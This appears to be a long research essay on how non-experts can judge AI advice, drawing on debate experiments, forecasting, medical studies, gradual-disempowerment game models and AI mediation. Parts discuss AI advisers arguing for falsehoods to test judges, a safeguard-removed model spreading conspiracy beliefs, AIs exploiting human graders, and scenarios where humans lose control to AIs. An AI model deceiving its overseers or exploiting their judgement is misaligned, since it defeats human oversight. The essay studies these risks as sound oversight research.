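Novices find it hard to judge an expert's argument, because judging most of its steps also takes expertise. Goldman suggests that they instead watch how two experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, polished replies are a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too. They are weaker still with AI, because a language model can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not the reply is right.

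Credentials are also less reliable for judging AI than for judging people. AI models have passed medical licensing exams, but these exams work for human doctors partly because people who pass usually have other abilities, such as noticing when a patient has left something out. An AI with the same score may not have those abilities.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. An intent-aligned AI has no interests of its own to push, which removes one reason for distrust. But it serves somebody's interests, and the minister should read the grid operator's report with that in mind. The minister's own adviser may also be sycophantic, leaning towards what the minister wants to hear.

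### Why a thousand copies count as one

Agreement among experts looks like the easiest evidence to use, and with AI it is the most misleading. Suppose an adviser endorses 80% of the true claims put to it and 20% of the false ones. A novice who starts at even odds and hears the adviser endorse a claim should move to odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. If a second adviser, equally good and fully independent, endorses it too, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. In general, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by

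P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) ÷ P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

Goldman applies this to a guru with slavish followers. A follower endorses whatever the guru endorses, true or false, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. The odds also stay the same for a less devoted follower who copies the guru only 40% of the time, as long as the follower is no more likely to copy a true claim than a false one.

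Copies of one AI model are close to being followers of this kind, because they share their training and therefore most of their blind spots. But a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If a hundred runs give five different answers, the novice learns that the model is probably guessing. If all hundred agree, the novice can rule out bad luck on a single run, but the model may still be making the same mistake every time.

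In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle that non-independent opinions add no further evidence is not true in general. A follower who picked a guru after careful comparison, for example, gives some evidence that the guru is worth following. But copies of a model did not pick one another, so this exception adds little weight to their agreement.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, have evidence of what happens when copies confer. They gave AI judges true or false background beliefs, showed them arguments on a factual question and had them discuss it in panels of seven. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy slipped during discussion from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In panels that mixed several companies' models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among the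 copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. (The mixed judges also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.)

A minister who wants a second opinion should therefore get it from a different company's model. The two models may still share errors, because developers train them on much of the same text.

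### Track records and forecasting

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. For example, hardly anybody today can check the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. An expert who keeps getting such claims right must know something, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy.

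AI advisers can build up a record much faster than people can. If one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 70%, telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 150 questions each. A minister makes perhaps a dozen major decisions in a term, too few to learn from experience which adviser is better, but a civil servant can put 150 questions to both in an afternoon. The questions should be about events that haven't happened yet, or the advisers may remember the answers from their training.

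Forecasting competitions do this on a large scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench puts the same questions about future events to AI models and to people, including superforecasters, who have outstanding records. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with an error score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and perfect foresight would score 0. If the trend at that time continued, AI would match the superforecasters around late 2026. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic had already come eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Models have improved a lot since, so the best AI forecasters may now be as good as the best people.

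Ranking advisers by their scores in forecasting tournaments is a serious reply to the circularity objection, because reading a league table takes very little judgement. But tournament questions have clear answers within months, so a high score is only indirect evidence about an adviser's judgement on whether to delay a launch.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) gives an everyday example of the difficulty in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the car stops well, you know that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if the grid got through the winter after a delay, neither the minister nor anyone else could be sure that the delay had prevented anything.

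### Trust that needs trust

Levy argues that all five kinds of evidence fail in the disputes where novices most need them. In the public argument over climate change, both sides have fluent debaters and people with excellent credentials. Those who reject the mainstream view include a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. People on that side explain away the scientific consensus as groupthink, and finding out whether scientists defer to each other too much takes detailed knowledge of the field. Each side also accuses the other of having a financial motive.

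According to Levy, people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend their trust from sources they already have to new ones. Someone who starts with good sources therefore ends up with more good ones, while someone who starts with bad sources ends up with more bad ones, even if both apply the criteria equally carefully. This resembles the circularity objection on a small scale, because the criteria improve the judgement only of people whose judgement is already fairly good.

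Levy's argument is persuasive about long-running public disputes, but these are an unusual sample of disputes. When a track record is easy to assess, people use it and the dispute ends. Levy makes this point to explain why such evidence doesn't help in the disputes that remain, but it also means that the evidence has settled many others. Few people, for example, struggle to decide whether to trust astronomers about eclipses.

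On Levy's account, too, the problem looks more like a threshold than a vicious circle. A minister who rightly trusts the national weather service can ask its staff how likely a severe cold snap is and which of two reports treats the risk properly. The minister needs some well-placed trust to begin with, but far less expertise than it would take to write either report.

### When checking is easier than producing

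A novice can sometimes check an answer directly instead of deciding whom to trust. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number may be beyond any computer, but once somebody has found them, anyone can check them by multiplying. The attack on HAWK was similarly easy to check because a sceptic could run it.

A claim that something is wrong also tends to be easier to check. The warning about cold weather depends on one specific fact, that nobody has tested the system below a certain temperature. The minister can't judge the engineering in either report, but can check this fact by asking for the list of test dates. The operator's claim that the risk is small depends on everything that might go wrong, so no single document could confirm it.

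Other kinds of advice are harder to check. A recommendation on pension reform may take thirty years to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things will have changed. A long argument can also look reasonable at every step and still contain a mistake that nobody can find.

AI safety researchers hope to make more advice checkable through debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Each AI has a reason to find the other's worst error, so the judge can concentrate on a few disputed points. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles the ordinary use of AI, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

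### What happens when the advisers argue

Three experiments with human judges tested both arrangements on questions with two possible answers. In each experiment, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AIs could read. The AIs could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

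In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge the truth of claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They took part in 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two opposing advisers.

Carro and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology and made sure that about half of their human judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

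| Human judges in | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (unaided judges serve as "before") | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped every time, and its gains were largest with the stories, the only case where a single adviser also helped. This was probably because the judges lacked information that verified quotations could supply. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges. When the judge already had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed, and in some tasks debate was no better than letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit of debate therefore seems to come from bringing out evidence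 rather than helping the judge weigh it.

The latest human results are also modest in absolute terms. Judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right 57.6% of the time, only somewhat better than chance. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. People who were at least 85% sure after hearing the arguments were right three times out of four, though only 28% of verdicts were that confident. A group that weights its members' verdicts by confidence may therefore recognise good advice better than any of its members would alone.

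Debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges. When the researchers gave them no background beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was just short of statistical significance. So a government can't hand the judging to a weaker AI and assume that debate will make it more accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One AI solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. Criticism helped in three of the five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the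 judges checked much less after receiving the criticism, which they treated as testimony to summarise.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. But it does suggest that judges need a fairly specific competence, which is being willing and able to check a particular objection. That takes much less skill than solving the problems, many of which the successful judges could not have solved themselves. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost nothing, so a minister could get most of the benefit by commissioning one independent critique.

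### What an honest adviser changes

An experiment in which the single adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is a fair test of whether people can catch a deceptive AI. But it is a poor guide to what happens with an aligned AI, which may be mistaken but would not deliberately defend a falsehood.

The detailed results of Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often an honest adviser must be right to help people. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the single adviser happened to argue for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people always responded like this, an adviser would improve their judgement as long as it was right more than about 52% of the time, and would do better than the debates did if it was right more than about 70% of the time.

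These judges were not good at telling true advice from false. They switched 75% of the time when they had the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, but also 51% of the time when they had the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. They did well with a truthful adviser mainly because it was truthful. This is a problem for the circularity objection, which assumes that advice helps only as far as the user can recognise it as good. People who follow most advice will benefit if most of it is good.

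The estimate does not solve the minister's problem. With one aligned adviser working for the ministry and another for the grid operator, the minister hears confident arguments on both sides and can no longer just go along with the adviser. People who trust their adviser also do badly when it is wrong about something important, because they are unlikely to notice.

### Doctors who ignore AI and doctors who obey it

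Medicine has some of the clearest evidence on how professionals handle AI advice, and it shows them both ignoring good advice and following bad advice. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources. They scored 76%, against 74% for the doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, partly because many had little practice using it.

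Radiologists in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues made the opposite mistake of trusting advice too much. The 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of their readings were correct, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

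The radiologists' results partly support the premise that recognising good advice takes competence. Experience more than doubled their resistance to bad advice, but beginners did as well as veterans when the suggestions were correct. A more accurate AI would therefore help beginners most.

Members of the public can also have free access to expert knowledge and still make little use of it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. AI models given the same descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in under 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some left out important symptoms, and others received the right suggestion among several and didn't pick it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may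 be better at asking for missing information.

### Persuasive and true

People with poor judgement on a subject can still respond to good arguments about it. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Three rounds of conversation reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, though most of them still believed the theory. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99% of a sample of the AI's claims true. The result is encouraging because believers in conspiracy theories have a reputation for being unmoved by evidence.

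But the AI had instructions to argue for the truth. In later experiments by some of the same researchers, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed was about as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. The participants in the first study may have been responding more to a patient, well-informed conversation than to the truth of what they heard.

Political persuasion gives more reason to worry. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Somebody who judges an adviser by how many factual claims it makes will therefore sometimes prefer the less accurate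 one.

Competition between advisers seems to change this. When Khan and colleagues selected for the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with two debaters. The debater defending the correct answer gained a larger advantage as the debaters became more persuasive. These debates were about short stories, and software verified the quotations, so the advantage may well disappear where nobody can verify anything.

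### Questions nobody can mark

Somebody can eventually see who was right about an eclipse, a diagnosis or a cipher. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *The argument from philosophical difficulty* that deciding how to direct humanity's future also means solving many philosophical problems, including how an AI should combine the wishes of different users and how to share the benefits of advanced AI fairly. No tournament will settle these problems. If a society adopts a mistaken theory of fairness, there may be no visible failure, and the people it harms may never learn that the theory was mistaken.

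Dai thinks people can only use their own judgement to tell whether an AI is making progress on such problems, and that it may be easier for an AI to exploit that judgement than to make progress. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because developers who reward the philosophical answers that human graders like will get an AI that is good at pleasing graders.

Illegible problems, which almost nobody is aware of, make an AI adviser's track record unreliable. If the adviser overlooks one, nobody counts the omission as an error. An adviser that is excellent at finding such problems could therefore have the same record as one that never finds any. The better adviser might even look worse, because it would keep raising concerns that seem to make no sense.

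A commenter on Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) replies that most of the philosophical problems could wait until advanced AI exists, if that AI is corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. A philosopher who now works on AI safety developed this idea in another exchange with Dai. A corrigible assistant would have no philosophical views of its own to impose. When asked a question, it would lay out the possible answers, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this for one question, and later philosophers can't fully trust the result, because people make mistakes and checking philosophy takes nearly as long as doing it.

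The last point also counts against the proposal. If checking is slow, people would have to take most of the AI's map on trust.

Dai answers that the map grows exponentially and nobody knows how much of it they need. If every position has five objections, every objection five replies, and so on, the sixth level alone has 15,625 entries for one position on one question. Reading them at fifty a day would take more than ten months. Choosing which branches to explore takes philosophical judgement, which the AI may lack. Even a complete map might not settle anything, since philosophers who have read the same literature routinely disagree. Dai expects many people would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions, especially if technological change made the questions urgent. Those who drew their own could easily get them wrong.

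The philosopher's proposal is still an improvement on how people answer these questions now. Human philosophers have no track record either, and few politicians consult them. If an assistant finds a contradiction in a minister's position, or an option nobody had considered, that is useful, and the minister can confirm it. Corrigibility also lets people change their minds later, unless they have already acted on the answer in a way they can't undo. But it allows changes for the worse too. The same commenter worries that public pressure could force an AI's operators to replace right answers with wrong ones.

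Some of the philosophy can be strictly proved. In population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people, philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some consequence that most people find unacceptable. A computer can check such a proof line by line, but that doesn't settle which of the unacceptable consequences the minister should accept.

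## Does good advice change what institutions do?

The energy minister believed the right report but could not get the cabinet to act on it. Much larger decisions can fail in the same way. According to Carlsmith, for example, a worldwide pause on AI development may mainly lack political will. But he grants in a footnote that a better understanding of the risks could make a meaningful difference, as could better ways to find, assess and enforce agreements that every side accepts.

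A lack of political will can mean several things. One president may think the danger is small. Another may take it seriously but expect a rival country to carry on in secret, or want to win the race anyway. A third may want a pause but lack the votes for it. Good advice, if believed, gives the first president a clear reason to change course, but it may not change what the others do.

### Two teams in a race

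Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept of gradual disempowerment in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In the online debate about the concept, one participant offered a simple model of how competition could cause people to lose their power even when AIs do what they ask.

Two teams, A and B, each consist of humans and their AI. The humans start in charge and decide whether to stay in charge for the next week. Only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. B's humans ask for the same, provided they are sure to stay in charge. The participant predicted that A would survive but its humans would no longer be in charge.

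The reasoning is that B's AI has fewer plans to choose from. If S is the set of all plans and H is the smaller set that keeps the humans in charge, then

highest power within H ≤ highest power within S

B can tie with A at best, and when only the stronger team survives, falling slightly behind is fatal. Good advice does not obviously help. A's adviser could warn A's humans that they are about to lose control, but if they add B's condition to their own request, they give up their advantage and must hope B doesn't drop the condition first.

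The participant who had expected powerful people to consult AI out of self-interest gave the main reply, asking why only one team could survive. They thought the model should measure how much power B loses relative to A, and whether that loss continues. They suggested a scenario with two AI companies at the start of a period of explosive progress, with governments doing nothing. Company A wants power for the AIs descended from its own, and company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely.

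If developers have solved alignment, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and still let the humans decide how to use the resources in the long run. It has to spend a tiny fraction of those resources on keeping the humans alive, so B loses almost nothing. Even if the winner takes everything, B's chance of winning is close to one half.

If alignment is still unsolved, B has to stop and work on it. The participant supposed that a one-month delay might give B an even chance of success. B would then stay ahead only if it had started more than a month ahead, which is true in two of the six months' range of starting positions:

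P(B wins) = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is a third of B's original chance. If the work took two months, B's chance would fall to 1/12, and if it took three, to zero. The even chance of success is also a guess, and the participant conceded that a substantial part of that chance would come from hastily deferring to AI systems whose trustworthiness is doubtful.

The circularity objection grants that AI is aligned, so the estimate of one half is the relevant one. If that estimate is right, competition alone doesn't necessarily stop B's humans from following good advice about keeping control.

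### Paying once or paying for ever

The participant who gave these estimates thought the disagreement was about how long B has to keep paying for safety. They expected a single payment to be enough, and thought their opponent expected B to have to keep paying permanently.

Even a small permanent loss can leave B much further behind than a larger one-time loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the teams start with equal power and would otherwise grow at the same rate. If keeping humans in charge reduces B's power by a tenth once, B stays at 90% of A's level. If it reduces B's power by 1% every month, B falls below 90% by the eleventh month and has about 30% of A's power after ten years (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30).

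One reason to expect a lasting cost is that people are slow. Once AIs can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a company that waits days for its managers to think will lose business to one that doesn't. People are also expensive. Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers, one employing a human and five AIs and the other employing ten AIs. Investors would presumably choose the second company, which could cut its prices and drive the first out of business.

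But the human in this example is an employee, and a company with no human employees can still have human owners. The participant who expected a one-off cost was content for AIs to make the decisions, and thought the important question was who ultimately gets to spend the profits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point: even if human labour becomes worthless, a small fraction of humans will by default still own assets that bring in a large income. Human workers may well be a lasting cost to a company, but it is much less clear that human owners are. (People who own nothing would find little comfort in this.)

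The case for a lasting burden is stronger if the humans want to be *sure* of staying in charge. An obedient AI might tell its users that it can build a successor that will beat their rivals, but that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Under enough pressure, they may tell it to go ahead, even though the advice was honest and they understood it. If they take the same gamble seven times, with independent risks, the chance that every successor is aligned falls to about 48%. They could check each successor more thoroughly, but they would have to repeat those checks with every generation.

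The reply is that an aligned AI would work to keep its successors aligned, so the risk might shrink quickly instead of staying at 10%. This is plausible, but nobody knows how fast the risk would shrink or whether the users would wait. Both teams would be safer if they could agree not to gamble.

### A bargain between rivals

AI might help arrange such an agreement. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes tools that could negotiate, process secrets confidentially, verify compliance with treaties and even enforce parts of them.

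Two developers, Ash and Birch, are each about to train a system that neither fully understands. Each can pause for safety work or race ahead. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to Ash and then to Birch.

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Ash pauses | 6, 6 | −8, 10 |
| Ash races | 10, −8 | 0, 0 |

Both companies' advisers correctly say that a joint pause is better for both than a race. But if Birch pauses, Ash gets 10 by racing and only 6 by pausing. If Birch races, Ash gets 0 by racing and loses 8 by pausing. The same is true for Birch, so each company does better by racing whatever the other does, and a cleverer adviser would reach the same conclusion.

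Goldhaber is more hopeful in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. If everyone had a trusted adviser that reasoned in ways all sides accepted, each side would know that the others were getting the same good advice. Goldhaber expects this to turn an adversarial game into a cooperative one.

If racing against a paused rival were worth 4 instead of 10, shared advice would be enough, because each company would prefer to pause as long as it expected the other to pause too, and the advice could create that expectation. Much therefore depends on what leaders think they would win. A chief executive who becomes convinced that winning would probably kill them too will value it at far less than 10. In such cases, advice about the risks can create political will, as Carlsmith's footnote allows. Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt, including that AI companies have an incentive to bias their advisers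 against concerns about catastrophe, and that trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than clever ones.

Suppose the companies still see the numbers in the table. They need an agreement that makes cheating unattractive, and they must also agree on how long the pause will last. Birch needs at least three months for its safety work, and Ash can accept at most five. Neither wants to reveal its limit, so Ash offers two months, Birch demands six, and the talks fail, even though both could accept a pause of three to five months.

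An AI mediator could hear both limits in confidence and propose four months. It would also have time, as human negotiators rarely do, to search through thousands of packages that combine the length of the pause with other terms, such as which safety research the companies share.

If the mediator always splits the difference, Ash can work out Birch's secret limit from the proposal and its own limit (2 × 4 − 5 = 3). The mediator can prevent this by choosing a point in the overlap at random. Stopping the companies from lying to the mediator is harder. Ash might claim a limit of three and a half months to get a shorter pause, and if Birch exaggerates too, the overlap disappears.

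Greater intelligence may not solve this. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when only the buyer knows what a good is worth to the buyer, and only the seller knows what it is worth to the seller, no procedure can in general secure every worthwhile sale if both can lie or walk away and nobody subsidises the deal. An AI could get round the problem if the companies let it read their accounts and plans, because it wouldn't have to rely on what they said. They might agree to this if they were sure it would reveal only its proposal.

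Confidential access would also help with verification. Human inspectors in Ash's data centres might pass its secrets to Birch. An AI inspector could examine the computing records, report only whether Ash had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both companies would have to trust the inspector, which is difficult if either built it.

To make their promises credible, Ash and Birch could each leave a deposit, F, with a bank and forfeit it if the inspector catches them cheating. Let m be the chance that it does, and suppose that a company it catches gains nothing from racing because its rival starts racing too. Ash then does better by keeping its promise if

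6 > 10 × (1 − m) − m × F

Better inspection can replace a lot of money and trust. If the inspector catches 10% of cheats, the deposit has to be more than 30, three times the prize for cheating. If it catches 20%, a deposit just over 10 is enough, and above 40% the companies need no deposit.

The companies still have to let the inspector in and pay the deposits, and each may prefer to leave setting up the scheme to the other. But this takes much less will than pausing on trust. The tools would be of little use if Ash wanted to race even when certain that Birch would stay paused, and if no feasible penalty would deter it. They would also fail if a third developer refused to sign and used the pause to overtake both.

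Forethought warns that the same tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, or lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them well. Anything that makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible, which could start a race to extort concessions.

### Experiments with AI mediators

Nobody has yet used AI to settle a dispute on this scale, but researchers have tested AI mediators on ordinary disagreements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments, with 5,734 adults in Britain. Small groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote down an opinion in private. An AI system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, then drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them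 and used these predictions to pick a winner. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

The researchers compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 439 participants in 75 groups and making one member of each group the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest advantage over mediators who were not professionals, but the AI took seconds rather than the minutes people needed. Group members' views also moved closer together after mediation by the AI, but not after they simply read each other's opinions.

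Less ambitious help may improve a conversation without bringing people's views any closer. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each chat about a divisive policy an AI that suggested how to word their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.

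A group statement is also not yet a decision. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose between candidates for an academic job. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In some groups, an AI that did not know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early favourites.

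All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33%) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (57%). This large gain didn't require members to judge whether the AI was right about the candidates. However, a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and AI help made unanimity much more likely, so some of the gain may have come from persuading the last member to agree, not from better use of the information. When the AI messaged members privately, they revealed only slightly more of what they alone knew about the best candidate, and that difference could easily be chance. Yet these groups did just as well as those in which the AI addressed everyone.

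The members also had no reason to hide anything, since they earned a bonus only if all three chose correctly. Córdova and colleagues mention the American agencies that each held clues to the September 11, 2001 attacks but did not put them together. Those agencies had rules and habits that discouraged sharing. An AI that reminds people to speak up is likely to help less when they could lose their jobs for doing so.

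Not every experiment finds a benefit. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities. On average, participants were equally satisfied and felt about equally heard whether or not they had an AI facilitator.

People's limited time is another obstacle. AI can combine thousands of opinions, but, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

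Such representatives might agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with an AI that started from that person's answer. In the most closely matched comparisons, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups had. Their agreement did not predict whether they had the right answer. If AIs bargained like this for Ash and Birch, they might agree to a deal that neither company would honour.

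*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related criticism of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation, in which people need not end up agreeing. People may also all endorse a statement because it avoids the hardest part of their dispute.

### From agreement to a decision

These experiments measured ratings, opinions and choices in exercises. The people who found common ground on the voting age had no power to change it, so the results can't show whether agreement reached through AI leads to action.

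Some consultations run by people have led to action. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Repeated consultations with patients, doctors and others affected by the rules produced a new formula that weighs ten factors, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator could have shortened the time spent drafting and combining opinions, but probably not the time officials needed to approve the formula and hospitals needed to adopt it.

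Iceland and Ireland show that the effect of advice can depend on whether the law makes a public vote binding. In 2011 a council of Icelandic citizens drafted a constitution with suggestions from the public, and the next year about two thirds of voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new one. The vote was advisory, and parliament never adopted the draft. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. Two thirds of voters agreed in a binding referendum in 2018, and abortion became legal within months.

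The level of public agreement was almost the same in both countries. Many other things differed, including how much each government wanted the change, so two cases can't prove that the binding vote was decisive. But a better mediator probably wouldn't have helped in Iceland, where voters had already agreed and members of parliament were free to ignore them.

### Widespread use and flat profits

Companies face fewer of these obstacles than governments, since a chief executive can usually act without a referendum. Even so, many use AI without seeing much effect on the company as a whole. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among organisations that use AI, the share expanding it across the business rose from 38% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, but the share of respondents who said that AI had added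 anything to their organisation's profits stayed at about 37%.

The individuals in the survey were much more positive. Of those who use AI in their jobs, 80% said it made them more productive and half said it helped them make better decisions. These are self-assessments and may be too generous. If they are roughly right, many employees are making better decisions without their organisations earning more as a result.

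Profit is an imperfect measure of whether a company acts on good advice. If all the firms in an industry use AI to cut costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits where they were. AI is also expensive, and about a fifth of respondents said its running costs had limited their use of it. Some respondents who saw no effect on overall profits reported savings in particular departments.

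In McKinsey's survey, about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of their organisation's profits to AI and called its impact significant, the same share as a year earlier. Their organisations tended to redesign their work around AI, while others added it to existing routines. McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign, and the survey can't show that the redesign caused the profits. Well-run companies may be better at both reorganising and making money. If so, the companies that gain most from AI were already well managed, as one would expect if the circularity objection is right.

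## Can AI be designed to need less wisdom from its users?

Designers could have an AI do some of the asking, judging and acting that its users would otherwise do. An AI adviser can raise a problem that nobody asked about. An AI that acts as a personal representative can look after someone's interests without waiting to be asked, and an AI with enough authority can make the decision itself. As the AI does more of this, its users need less wisdom but keep less control.

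### An adviser that speaks up

Christiano's definition of alignment allows an AI to volunteer advice. A human assistant doing their best for an employer would report a fire in the building without being asked. If the energy minister's adviser had access to the test records, it could likewise bring up the cold weather unprompted.

An adviser could also question the request. When the grid operator asked for the best case for launching on time, its AI could have written the case and added that the missing test was a serious weakness. But it would have told the operator, not the minister, because an AI that secretly informed the minister would be serving somebody other than its user.

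If leaders would ask an AI for advice only half the time, having it volunteer the advice doubles uptake. But frequent warnings can make people worse at the next step, deciding which advice to heed. Many hospitals use software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings. Doctors were often right to override them, since many didn't matter for the patient in question, but the habit may lead them to dismiss important warnings too.

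Suppose an AI adviser reviews 1,000 decisions, ten of which contain a serious mistake. It catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 15% of its warnings are correct, and a busy minister will soon stop reading them. If a better adviser cuts the false alarm rate to 0.5%, about 64% of its warnings are correct. So a cleverer AI can give better advice and also make people more likely to follow it, because they have more reason to listen.

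People lose fairly little control, since they still make every decision, but the adviser influences what they think about. A minister who gets three warnings a week will probably spend the week on those three problems.

### The character of an AI

How readily an AI speaks up is part of what MacAskill calls its character. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described a range of possible characters. One extreme is a wholly obedient AI, which is like a hammer that its owner can use to hit a nail or somebody's head. The other is an AI with its own goals, which might help people only if they paid it.

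Unlike a hammer, today's AIs already refuse some uses, such as helping to design smallpox. MacAskill would go further and give them "prosocial drives", without having them promote a particular moral view. They could nudge users towards choices that the users would approve of on reflection, or that clearly benefit society with little downside for the user.

MacAskill thinks this matters because AIs will advise heads of state, run weapons projects and act as many people's closest confidants. People will hand over more and more decisions, often without strong views about them, and will be happy to let the AI guide them. In those cases, the AI's character can determine the outcome.

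Pension schemes show how much a designer can achieve when people have no firm plans. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had started enrolling new employees in its savings plan automatically. They could still opt out, but 86% of new employees took part, compared with 49% of those who had joined in the year before the change. The company only had to choose a good default once to raise participation, without employees having to become wiser about retirement.

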